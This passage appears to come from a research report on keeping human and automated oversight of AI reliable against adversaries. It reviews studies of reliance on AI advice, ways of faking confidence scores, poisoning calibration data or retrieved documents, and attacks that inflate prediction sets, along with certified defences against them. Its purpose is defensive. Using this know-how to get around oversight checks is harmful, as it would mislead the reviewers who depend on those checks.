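Military training might make people more careful with AI advice, or more willing to follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained (the high-confidence version) or still being tested.

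In easier trials with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, civilians switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. Those rates include trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The true difference may be larger, because cadets probably had more chances to make this mistake. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only participants who were right at first, and cadets were right more often during practice (77% against 52%).

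The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, 45.1% for civilians and 44.4% for cadets, but these figures are hard to interpret. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easier trial with AI advice were counted, so the total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were already right and kept their answer would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

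Training may explain why cadets accepted wrong advice less often than civilians. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, and they scored higher than the civilians on knowledge of AI. But Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training was the cause. Cadets are a selected group, and they took part in 2025, while the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Knowledge of AI also didn't predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

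Training could even make people easier to manipulate if it teaches them to look for signals that an adversary can forge. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had the high-confidence description, while the matched civilians hardly responded to it. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as cadets paying attention to evidence of testing. That is usually sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

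### Strike decisions and source data

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier highlighted in *AI for Military Support* (August 2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve military strikes, using a replica of a real system that recommends targets. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage.

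*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that, in a study Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, more information about the recommendation removed that difference. A reader who commented on Schneier's post described the additional information as three points of source data. Information about the AI's inputs thus seems to have made people as willing to rely on the AI as on a human officer.

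The study found no automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. But it compared AI advisers with human ones, so it can't show whether people accept too much wrong advice from both. A higher approval rate also doesn't mean better decisions. If an opponent can plant the source data, showing it to reviewers could make a false recommendation more convincing. Showing the data protects reviewers only if they can check it against something the opponent doesn't control.

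### Choosing what reviewers see

Showing people an unmanipulated confidence score can help them judge when to follow an AI. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence levels followed its right suggestions more and its wrong ones less. But the review by Raees and Papangelis lists displaying uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. The benefit seems to depend on the task and on whether people know enough to act on a low score.

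Overseers can compare percentages with later results more easily than phrases like "fairly likely", which can mean different things to different reviewers and so make manipulation harder to detect. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) warns that numbers can suggest more precision than a system has and that people with weak numeracy may misread them. Pairing each percentage with a short verbal label that has a fixed definition would help those readers and keep the number available for audits.

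Designers could also adjust the number to suit human psychology. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried to compensate. They used a standard formula for the probability a person perceives when shown p:

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71.

Under this formula, people perceive a displayed 90% as 79%, so the system would display about 90% to convey 79%. In experiments on rain forecasts and loan approvals, calibrating the scores without this adjustment hardly changed people's decisions. With it, decisions followed the model's predictions more closely, although trust ratings stayed about the same. This closer agreement is a poor reason to use the adjustment where an adversary may control the prediction, because people would also follow false scores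 more closely. The adjustment would also show reviewers deliberately inaccurate numbers.

General warnings have had disappointing results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Its 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each method reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but the methods generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. Some participants also became more confident after making poor decisions.

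None of these experiments tested a confidence range, such as "70 to 90%", or a warning that a case falls outside the conditions the system was tested in. A range shows how uncertain the score is, but an adversary who can narrow it has another way to create false confidence. A warning is harder to manipulate if it depends on a recorded fact, such as a new camera or document source, rather than the model's own assessment. But reviewers may learn to ignore warnings that appear too often.

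Explanations can make people more confident without improving their judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but increased their confidence. The experiment was small, with about 27 people, judging by its statistics. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

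Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) looked for sources to check claims, and links at least let a reviewer do this. But citations were also among the most persuasive features in the study of adversarial explanations, so the display should show whether a separate program has found the cited passage. Fan and colleagues suggest marking unverified citations but haven't tested this, and a verified citation could still lead to a poisoned document.

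*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moves towards the AI's confidence and can become less accurate as a result. An overseer who wants an independent opinion should therefore record the reviewer's answer and confidence before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis also list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance. It takes more time, so an overseer might reserve it for high-stakes cases.

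### A trial with altered confidence

An organisation can measure these effects on its own reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. The cases should be about as difficult as real ones and include both right and wrong AI answers. The tester prepares each case in four versions: with no score, with the system's honest score, with a raised score and with a lowered score. Each reviewer should see each case only once but see all four versions across different cases. Assigning the versions at random then prevents strict reviewers or difficult cases from affecting one version more than another.

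The trial should otherwise keep the normal procedure. If reviewers usually see the AI's answer first, asking them to answer before seeing it could make them more careful than they are in practice. The tester can instead count how many wrong AI answers the reviewers accept and how many right ones they reject. To calculate the two reliance rates defined earlier, the tester can have a separate group answer first.

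These are invented results for a trial of this kind:

| | No score | Honest score | Raised score | Lowered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 38% | 30% | 43% | 22% |
| Right answers rejected | 20% | 15% | 11% | 33% |

In the table, raising the score makes reviewers accept another 13 of every 100 wrong answers, and lowering it makes them reject another 18 of every 100 right ones. Compared with showing no score, an honest score makes them accept 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 and reject 5 fewer right ones per 100. An adversary can cancel the first benefit by raising the scores of 8/13 (about 62%) of the wrong answers, and the second by lowering the scores of 5/18 (about 28%) of the right ones. These reviewers are therefore more vulnerable to lowered scores than to raised ones.

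The tester would need about 210 decisions on wrong answers for each of those two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 43% at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty-one reviewers could supply them if each judged ten wrong answers with honest scores and ten with raised scores. The trial would need more reviewers if some were much easier to influence than others.

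The tester can vary the altered scores, for example from 60% to 75%, 90% and 98%, to find the level at which reviewers stop checking. Another version should raise the scores of wrong answers and lower those of right ones, since people find reversed confidence very hard to correct. To test explanations, the tester can show all reviewers the same wrong answer and score, but give some a plain explanation and others one with citations and an expert tone. Any difference in acceptance would then come from the explanation, which the comparison by Fan and colleagues couldn't establish.

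Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. If most test cases contain errors, reviewers may become suspicious of everything, so the tester should include plenty of correct answers and spread the cases over several weeks. A technical block must stop the system from acting on any decision about a test case. The tester must also keep the altered scores out of the calibration data that the overseer uses to set cut-offs, because they would corrupt it.

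After any training or change to the display, the organisation should repeat the trial with new cases and compare how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The people who learned that their AI was overconfident accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, so counting only accepted errors would have made their training look successful.

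## Making confidence estimates harder to move

However well an organisation trains its reviewers, an opponent may still be able to change the scores they see. Several technical defences make that harder. They differ in how much researchers have proved about them and in which opponents they cover:

| Defence | What it offers | Opponent it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Scores that known attacks move less, without proof | One using attacks like those in training |
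| Randomised smoothing | Proven limits on how far each score can move | One who changes an input by up to a stated amount |
| Certified calibration | A limit on how far calibration can worsen across many cases | The same |
| Robust conformal prediction | A set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate | The same |
| Voting across separate groups of data | A set of answers that provably stays the same | One who tampers with a stated number of training or held-out examples |

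Researchers have tested these defences mostly on image classifiers.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, a program attacks each training image, and the developer trains the model to label the attacked version correctly. The program then attacks the updated model, and the cycle repeats. The method is meant to protect labels. In a 2024 study, Ledda and colleagues examined whether it also protects uncertainty scores by attacking the 15 CIFAR-10 models described earlier and eight ImageNet models, all adversarially trained.

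Their theoretical argument covers a choice between two classes. Suppose the evidence gives the likelier class a probability of z. With enough data, ordinary training leads a model to report z. If an attacker can shift the reported probability by up to β, the report that does best in adversarial training is lower:

z − β(2z − 1).

With z at 90% and β at 20 percentage points, the model should report 74%. An attacker who wants to create false confidence then has to move the score further. False doubt also becomes harder to create, because doubt is greatest where a model switches from one label to another, and adversarial training makes that point harder to reach. This argument assumes that training settles into an ideal balance, and Ledda and colleagues offer the argument as a guide rather than a complete theory.

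With no attack, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models were underconfident, with average confidence 9 to 39 percentage points below their accuracy. Attacks that raised confidence made only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models overconfident. Some of this protection therefore comes from scores that were already too low before the attack. An overseer with a 98% cut-off would have to review many correct answers, and rescaling the scores upwards to fix that would raise the attacked scores too.

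The 2024 study had no ordinarily trained models for comparison. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two kinds of training, using four attacks that changed confidence but left every label alone. These are the calibration errors with no attack and with the most damaging of the four, at budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet:

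| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| Adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training prevented most of the damage from attacks, but on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model was worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary model was under the worst attack. Whether the method helps depends on the model, so an overseer should measure calibration with and without attacks before adopting it.

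### Limiting a score with random noise

A model that resists every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing limits how far any attack can move an image classifier's confidence by making a small change to the image. The overseer runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and averages the confidence. A small change to the original image hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so the average can't move far.

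Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the average confidence on the clean image. Let r be the total size of the attack, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The confidence under attack then lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

An overseer can use these limits to set a safer cut-off. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, an attack can raise a confidence of 98% to at most 99.5%. If the overseer requires 99.5%, every accepted case would have scored at least 98% without an attack. But the stricter cut-off also makes it easier for an attacker to force a case into review by lowering its confidence. Only cases that would score at least about 99.9% without an attack are certain to stay above the cut-off under an attack of this size.

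These limits also cover only small attacks. If an attack with a total size of 0.125 changes all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image equally, it can move each by just over half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Many of the attacks on image classifiers described earlier could move each value by eight steps, for a total size of about 1.7.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues use the limits on individual confidence scores to calculate how far an attack could worsen calibration across a whole set of cases, and call the result certified calibration. They include only cases whose predicted label provably stays the same under attacks of the permitted size, so these attacks can change confidence but not accuracy.

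Their proof concerns the Brier score, the average squared distance between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The worst attack pushes every right answer to its lower limit and every wrong answer to its upper limit. Suppose three right answers have 90% confidence, one wrong answer has 60%, and an attack can move each by 10 points. The Brier score is

(3 × 0.1² + 0.6²) / 4 = 0.0975

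without an attack, and at worst

(3 × 0.2² + 0.7²) / 4 = 0.1525.

Expected calibration error is harder to bound because an attack can move an answer from one bin to another, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Emde and colleagues therefore use a numerical solver to search over confidences and bins at the same time. The solver finds combinations with high calibration error but can't prove that it has found the worst one, so the true worst-case error could be higher than the solver's estimate.

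They also tried a form of adversarial training that attacks calibration instead of labels. The table shows the solver's worst calibration error for CIFAR-10 models with close to the best provable accuracy at each attack size. The last column takes the better of two versions of the new training:

| Total attack size | Answers provably right | Ordinary adversarial training | Training on calibration attacks |
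|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The new training was only about 3% slower and clearly helped against larger attacks, though it improved results on ImageNet by just 1 or 2%. Even so, an overseer learns little from knowing that the calibration error could be as high as 41%. That figure also leaves out the direction of the error and the cases whose label an attack could change. The limits on a single answer's score are more useful to someone deciding whether to accept that answer.

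### Conformal prediction from the start

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer and its confidence score with a set of possible answers. The overseer chooses how often the set should contain the correct answer, a rate called coverage. The method works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

The overseer needs some examples with known answers that played no part in training. The overseer scores each example by how poorly the right answer fits the model's output. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a right answer with a probability of 85% scores 0.15.

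Suppose there are 99 examples and the target is 90%. The overseer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new case, the system scores every possible answer the same way and returns each answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.62 and the model gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 33% and "fox" 17%, the scores are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83, so the system returns only "cat".

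The overseer uses the 90th score because the new case brings the total to 100. When the scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold. The set therefore contains the right answer with 90% probability. A poor model doesn't break this guarantee, but it produces larger sets. With n examples and a target of 1 − α, the overseer uses the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 98% target needs at least 49 examples, because with fewer the required rank would exceed the number of scores.

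The argument depends on the new case and the held-out examples being exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. An opponent who alters new images but not the held-out ones breaks this assumption. If the attack raises the right answer's score by 0.08, every right answer that would have scored between 0.54 and 0.62 drops out of its set. If 12% of cases fall in that range, coverage drops from 90% to 78%. Real attacks can reduce coverage much further. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, found that coverage for an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier quickly fell to almost zero under very small changes.

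### Keeping the guarantee under attack

The robust version raises the threshold by the most that an attack could raise the right answer's score. If that is 0.08, the overseer moves the threshold from 0.62 to 0.70. Any right answer that scores 0.62 or less on the clean image scores at most 0.70 on the attacked one, so the set still contains it and coverage stays at 90% or more. The higher threshold also lets in more wrong answers. In the example above, "dog" scores 0.67, so the set now contains both "cat" and "dog".

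Randomised smoothing can provide the 0.08 limit on how far an attack can raise the score. If the score is averaged over copies of the input with added noise (σ = 0.25), an attack with a total size of about 0.055 can raise it from 0.62 to at most 0.70. To cover attacks with a total size of 0.125, the threshold would have to rise to 0.79, and the prediction set would include every answer with an average probability of at least 21%.

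In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) found tighter limits on how far an attack can move the scores by using the whole spread of scores across the noisy copies instead of only their average. Their sets were smaller than those of an earlier method with the same guarantee, and coverage under attack stayed above the target. But they ran the classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each image, so an overseer with 10,000 cases a day would need 100 million runs a day.

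Using fewer copies makes the estimates less certain, and the threshold must also allow for that. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski ran the 2024 method on ImageNet with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, it returned all 1,000 classes, a set that always contains the right answer but gives the overseer no information about which class it is.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method reduces the computation by counting the noisy copies on which a possible answer scores well enough to pass. The set includes the answer if it passes on a large enough share of them. Suppose the required share is 60% on clean data. With σ = 0.25 and an attack of total size 0.125, a right answer that would have passed on 60% of copies will still pass on at least 40%, so the overseer lowers the requirement to 40%. This calculation is done once for all cases, whereas the 2024 method needs a separate one for each held-out or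 new example. Shares are also easier to estimate, and about 150 copies were enough for small sets on CIFAR-10. That would cut the daily total to 1.5 million runs, which the researchers still consider a heavy load.

They distinguish their guarantee from a weaker one by Ghosh and others, which holds on average over all possible small changes to an image. The weaker guarantee is better suited to random disturbances than to opponents, who will look for the most harmful change.

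### Poisoned calibration data

An opponent who can change the held-out examples doesn't need to alter new cases. The opponent has to lower the threshold to make the sets miss more right answers. One way is to change the label of an example the model got wrong to match the model's answer, so that it no longer counts as an error.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 90% target. Their defence calculates how far a given number of changed labels could have moved the threshold and uses the most cautious value:

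| Labels changed | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, robust method | Average robust set on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 classes |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 classes |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 classes |

The calibration sets were small, generally 100 to 150 examples, which helps explain why a single label mattered. The calculation took a few minutes, and the prediction sets grew only slightly. Protecting against altered images enlarged them more. When the defence allowed for changes of total size 0.25 to every held-out image, the average prediction set contained 7.3 of the ten classes.

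Another approach limits how much any one example can affect the result. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, divided 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images into 22 groups. They calculated a separate threshold from each group and used it to produce a set of classes. The final set contains the classes that appear in enough of the 22 sets. An image's content determines its group, so adding, deleting or relabelling one image changes at most one of the 22 sets.

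With 22 groups and a 90% target, a class needs 18 votes to enter the set. A class with all 22 votes can withstand four tampered examples, and for over 93% of test images, four tampered examples could not remove any class. A fifth ends this protection for every class, because even a class that started with 22 votes could drop to 17. Protection against added classes lasts much longer, since even 15 tampered examples could not enlarge the set for over 87% of images. The method is thus better at preventing false doubt than at keeping right answers in the set. The average set contained only 0.94 classes, so some sets were empty.

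Poisoned training data are harder to defend against. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and scored each class by how many classifiers chose it. The average prediction set grew to 3.18 classes, and only about 34% of sets were provably safe from losing a class when an attacker tampered with four training images. Each classifier learns from a hundredth of the data, which reduces accuracy, and this loss is a serious obstacle on datasets with more classes. Computing the guarantees takes only about a minute when both kinds of data may be poisoned.

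The opponent described earlier, who slipped 400 easy cases into the calibration data, would overwhelm a defence built to withstand four or even 15. The defence is useful only if something else, such as control over who may add examples, keeps the number of planted examples low.

### Calibrating on attacked examples

A less demanding defense is for the defender to attack the held-out images before setting the threshold. Qian and Xing (November 2025) studied this in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. The attack raises the scores of the right answers, which raises the threshold. If an opponent then uses the same attack at the same strength, new and held-out images are exchangeable and coverage returns to its target. Coverage stays above the target if the opponent's attack is weaker and falls below it if the attack is stronger.

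The overseer rarely knows the attack's strength in advance, so Qian and Xing looked for a range of strengths over which coverage would stay close enough to the target. They tested two kinds of network on four image collections. With a 90% target and held-out images attacked at 8/255 or 16/255, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for a range of nearby strengths. Their theory predicts that a stronger attack on the held-out images will shift this range without widening it, but in the experiments the range also widened, so the theory seems incomplete.

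Adversarial training also helped. Under attack, models trained this way returned much smaller prediction sets than ordinary models did, which adds to the evidence that it can protect uncertainty estimates.

The method needs no noisy copies and can handle larger changes than smoothing can. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that an earlier smoothing method failed to keep its coverage under an attack of 8/255. At full budget, such an attack has a total size of about 1.7, and a proof for much smaller attacks doesn't apply to it.

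But calibrating on attacked examples does not guarantee coverage under attacks that differ from the ones the overseer used. Qian and Xing attacked both the held-out and the new images with a single-step method. An attack refined over many steps could raise scores further within the same budget, and coverage would then fall. An overseer who uses this method should calibrate with the strongest attack available and recalibrate when a stronger one appears.

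### What a coverage guarantee allows

Like overall accuracy, 90% coverage is an average that can hide failures on high-stakes cases. If those cases make up 5% of the total, coverage could be only 52% on them and 92% on the rest. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the simple score used above tends to cover easy examples more often than the target rate and hard ones less often. If there are enough high-stakes examples, the overseer can reduce the problem by using them alone to set a separate threshold for such cases.

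The guaranteed coverage is also an average over the sets of held-out examples that the overseer might have drawn. With 99 examples, roughly two-thirds of those sets give a true coverage between about 87% and 93%. With 999, that range narrows to about one percentage point either side of 90%.

A more serious problem arises when the overseer acts only on sets with a single answer and defers the rest. A 90% guarantee allows ten sets in 100 to miss the right answer. Suppose an opponent adds a second answer to each of the other 90 sets and leaves the ten misses with one wrong answer each. Coverage is still 90%, but the overseer is wrong every time they act. The tester should therefore measure accuracy among single-answer sets under attack, as well as coverage.

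For individual cases, Scholten and Günnemann's voting method guarantees only that tampering won't change the prediction set. If the set was wrong before the tampering, it will still be wrong afterwards.

Wide sets can themselves be the opponent's aim. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that makes sets as large as possible without knowing the overseer's target. They ran it on CIFAR-10 models that had gone through different kinds of adversarial training:

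| Attack used in training | Average set, no attack | Average set, under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 2.00 classes | 7.29 classes |
| Ten-step | 4.15 classes | 4.50 classes |
| The new attack itself | 1.24 classes | 3.11 classes |

Coverage stayed at 89 or 90% in all three cases because Bao and colleagues attacked the held-out images as well as the new ones. An overseer who monitored only coverage would have seen nothing wrong. But sets can't contain more than ten classes, so an average of 7.29 means that at least 69% of them contained more than one and would have gone to review. The average set size of the model trained on ten-step attacks hardly changed, but its sets were already so large that it would have overwhelmed reviewers even without an attack.

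Training on the new attack gave the best results, although the sets still more than doubled. Another common attack enlarged that model's sets slightly more, to an average of 3.24 classes. An overseer should therefore limit the average set size, or the share of cases deferred, as well as setting a coverage target, because a defence can meet its coverage guarantee by treating every case as uncertain.

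### Changes that no pixel limit covers

The proofs for altered inputs also hold only if the opponent's changes stay within a set limit. A proof for changes of total size 0.25 gives no protection against someone who can replace the whole image, cover part of it with a sticker or photograph a different scene. Before relying on such a proof, the overseer has to check whether anything in the real system keeps the opponent within that limit.

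This is a particular problem for language models that read retrieved documents. Some of the methods above work on data other than images. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested theirs on a network of scientific papers, each described by a list of the words it contains, and allowed an opponent to add one word to a paper's list and delete up to three. But a plausible false document may differ from a true one in hundreds of words, which no small limit on word changes would cover. It may also differ only in a single number that reverses the conclusion, and a limit loose enough to allow that change could also allow changes that ought to alter the answer.

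A useful guarantee for retrieved text would have to be based on the number of false documents instead, for example that the answer stays the same if any one of five documents is false. Voting could provide this, as it does for held-out examples, if the system answers from each document separately and one false document can change only one vote. But a system that reads documents separately can't combine facts from several of them, and the right answer may lose the vote when only one document contains it. The guarantee would also no longer hold if an opponent planted more documents than it allowed for, so the overseer would need another way to limit how many of the retrieved documents one opponent can supply.

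## Organising checks so that one deceived source cannot decide

An answer that one false document could not change may still be wrong if an opponent has planted three. The overseer therefore needs evidence that arrives through several separate channels, and has to know whether one opponent could control them all.

### Jones's lemma

The physicist R. V. Jones worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. According to the maxim named after him, deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information. But, up to a point, the target is also more likely to believe a deceiver who controls more of those channels.

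In 2011, Fuchs and Khargonekar, in *Games, Deception, and Jones’ Lemma*, turned this into a game. A drug dealer hides drugs in a warehouse or a community centre, and the police can raid only one of them. Informants tell the police where the drugs are, but the dealer can bribe them to lie. In the simplest version, informants who haven't taken a bribe are always right, so one honest report would expose the lie and the dealer has to bribe everyone. Deception is worthwhile only while

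n × c ≤ G,

where n is the number of informants and c is the price of each bribe. G is how much better off the dealer is if the police raid the community centre when it is empty rather than when the drugs are there. If G is $60,000 and each bribe costs $10,000, the dealer can afford to corrupt six informants but not seven.

Below that limit, adding informants doesn't make the dealer lie less often. Each lie takes more resources, but the police respond by believing the informants more, so each lie is more likely to work. Similarly, an organisation that adds a check and then becomes less vigilant could be lied to just as often as before.

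The limit also depends on the dealer having to bribe each informant separately. If they all get their information from one person, bribing that person is enough, however many informants there are.

### The arithmetic of shared sources

Suppose three channels support a claim, each channel is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each is nine times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, so their combined support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729.

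Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an opponent controls all three and would make them support the claim whether or not it was true. The evidence then favours the claim by only

(0.95 × 0.9³ + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05) ≈ 15 to 1.

For an overseer who started with even odds, that means a 94% chance that the claim is true, below the 98% cut-off in earlier examples.

Making the channels more accurate would hardly help. If each were right 99% of the time, the ratio would rise to only 19 to 1, and no level of accuracy could raise it above 20 to 1 while the risk of control stayed at 5%. Reducing that risk to 1% would raise the ratio to 67 to 1, even if the channels were no more accurate than before.

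Adding channels that the same opponent could control can make things worse:

| Channels, all in agreement | No risk of control | 5% risk that an opponent controls them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The right-hand column falls after three channels because honest channels sometimes make mistakes. Ten honest channels would all support a true claim only 35% of the time, so perfect agreement starts to suggest that someone arranged it. A careful opponent could avoid suspicion by letting one or two channels disagree.

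A fourth channel that the opponent can't reach is much more useful. If it is also right 90% of the time and supports the claim, the ratio rises from 15:1 to about 131:1, and the claim passes the 98% cut-off. If it contradicts the claim, the ratio falls to 1.6:1, and the overseer should send the case for review.

The same arithmetic applies to three AI models that read the same documents, where the 5% is the chance that an opponent has planted documents that lead all three to the same answer. Using different models protects against mistakes that only one of them makes, but a fourth model reading the same documents adds little protection against the opponent. In the browser tests described earlier, one misleading comment cut the accuracy of all four decision models to below 50%.

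A tester can measure how often the models fail on the same questions. Suppose each of three models gives the planted answer to 40% of poisoned questions. If their failures were independent, all three would give it to about 6% of the questions. If all three give it to 35%, the second and third models add little protection beyond the first.

Channels can also share a step in how information is processed, which is less obvious than a shared document. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, Jones described each channel as a chain of links. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, radio operators copied down enemy signals and codebreakers decrypted them. Other experts corrected errors, and specialists then edited the text and compared it with other information before passing it on. An opponent who controls a link shared by two channels controls both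 channels. In an AI system, two document collections may depend on one search program, or two models may read a summary that a third model wrote.

Jones also advised looking more closely at each channel, so that an opponent has more details to forge. In addition to what a retrieved document claims, an overseer could check when it first appeared, who could edit it and whether older copies agree.

### Why more evidence and more suspicion may not help

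Jones's advice to open more channels seems to conflict with Heuer's view that collecting more intelligence would do little to prevent deception. In the experiments Heuer cites, people given more information generally became more confident but no more accurate, because they fitted it into what they already believed. But he made an exception for evidence that clearly favours one explanation over another. Such evidence can come from a channel the opponent doesn't control, but probably not from ten more documents on the same website.

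Being more alert to deception can also backfire, as it did for the targets mentioned earlier who dismissed an enemy's genuine plans as fabrications. Analysts who distrust all their evidence have to rely more on their preconceptions, which deceivers usually exploit. Heuer compares them to a magician's audience, whose alertness doesn't protect them because the magician uses it to control where they look.

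Even exposing a false report may not undo its effect. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers told some that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their actual performance. After the researchers admitted this, both the participants and people who had only watched still tended to believe the false feedback.

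Heuer's tentative explanation is that people think of reasons for what they have been told, and those reasons still seem plausible after the original evidence has been discredited. Telling a reviewer that a document was false may therefore not be enough, so someone who has never seen it should judge the case again. A language model can judge the case afresh without the document, provided no summary or note based on it remains.

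People also tend to treat evidence as either reliable or worthless. If a conclusion depends on three independent reports, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. Someone who accepts each report as true will be far too confident in the conclusion.

### Heuer's proposals and later tests

Heuer wanted analysts to write down several explanations, some involving deception and some not, and to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. Evidence that seems to support the favoured explanation may fit the others equally well. He also suggested having competing teams examine the same question, or asking someone to argue that a deception is under way.

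He advised analysts to look for missing evidence, which people easily overlook. In one study, experts saw a diagram of the ways a system could fail. Their judgments suffered when the researchers left out parts of the diagram, even though the omissions should have been easy to notice.

How much a missing piece of evidence should count depends on how likely it was to appear. Suppose a supplier writes to say that it has changed its bank account, and a secure register has a 90% chance of showing the change if it is real and a 10% chance if the letter is fake. If the register shows no change, the odds that the letter is genuine fall by a factor of nine. If the register would show only 20% of real changes and 5% of fake ones, the odds fall by only about a sixth.

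For questions too complex for one analyst, Heuer proposed a counterdeception staff to ensure that someone examined the possibility of deception. His main example was whether the Soviet Union had misled the United States about Soviet missiles. He didn't want the staff to become an elite group or to argue automatically that deception had occurred, and he admitted that any reorganisation could create new problems.

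Heuer later developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst compares every piece of evidence with every explanation and favours the one that the evidence contradicts least. Official US and British handbooks adopted it, but *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) noted that there was little evidence about whether such techniques worked.

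The experimental results are mostly discouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts recently trained in ACH with others from the same cohort who had not been. The ACH group was marginally less accurate and less coherent, meaning that its members' estimates broke the rules of probability more, for example by not adding up to 100%. In a 2020 experiment with 227 people, Karvetski and Mandel used evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to what an overseer faces when deception is possible. ACH again failed to make people's judgments more coherent. In a 2019 experiment, Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

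ACH may be especially misleading about deception. Dhami and colleagues point out that it departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. Suppose 2% of documents from a source are false, and an odd detail is five times as likely in a false document as in a true one. ACH would favour "false" because the detail is less consistent with "true". By Bayes' rule, the chance that the document is false is only 9%.

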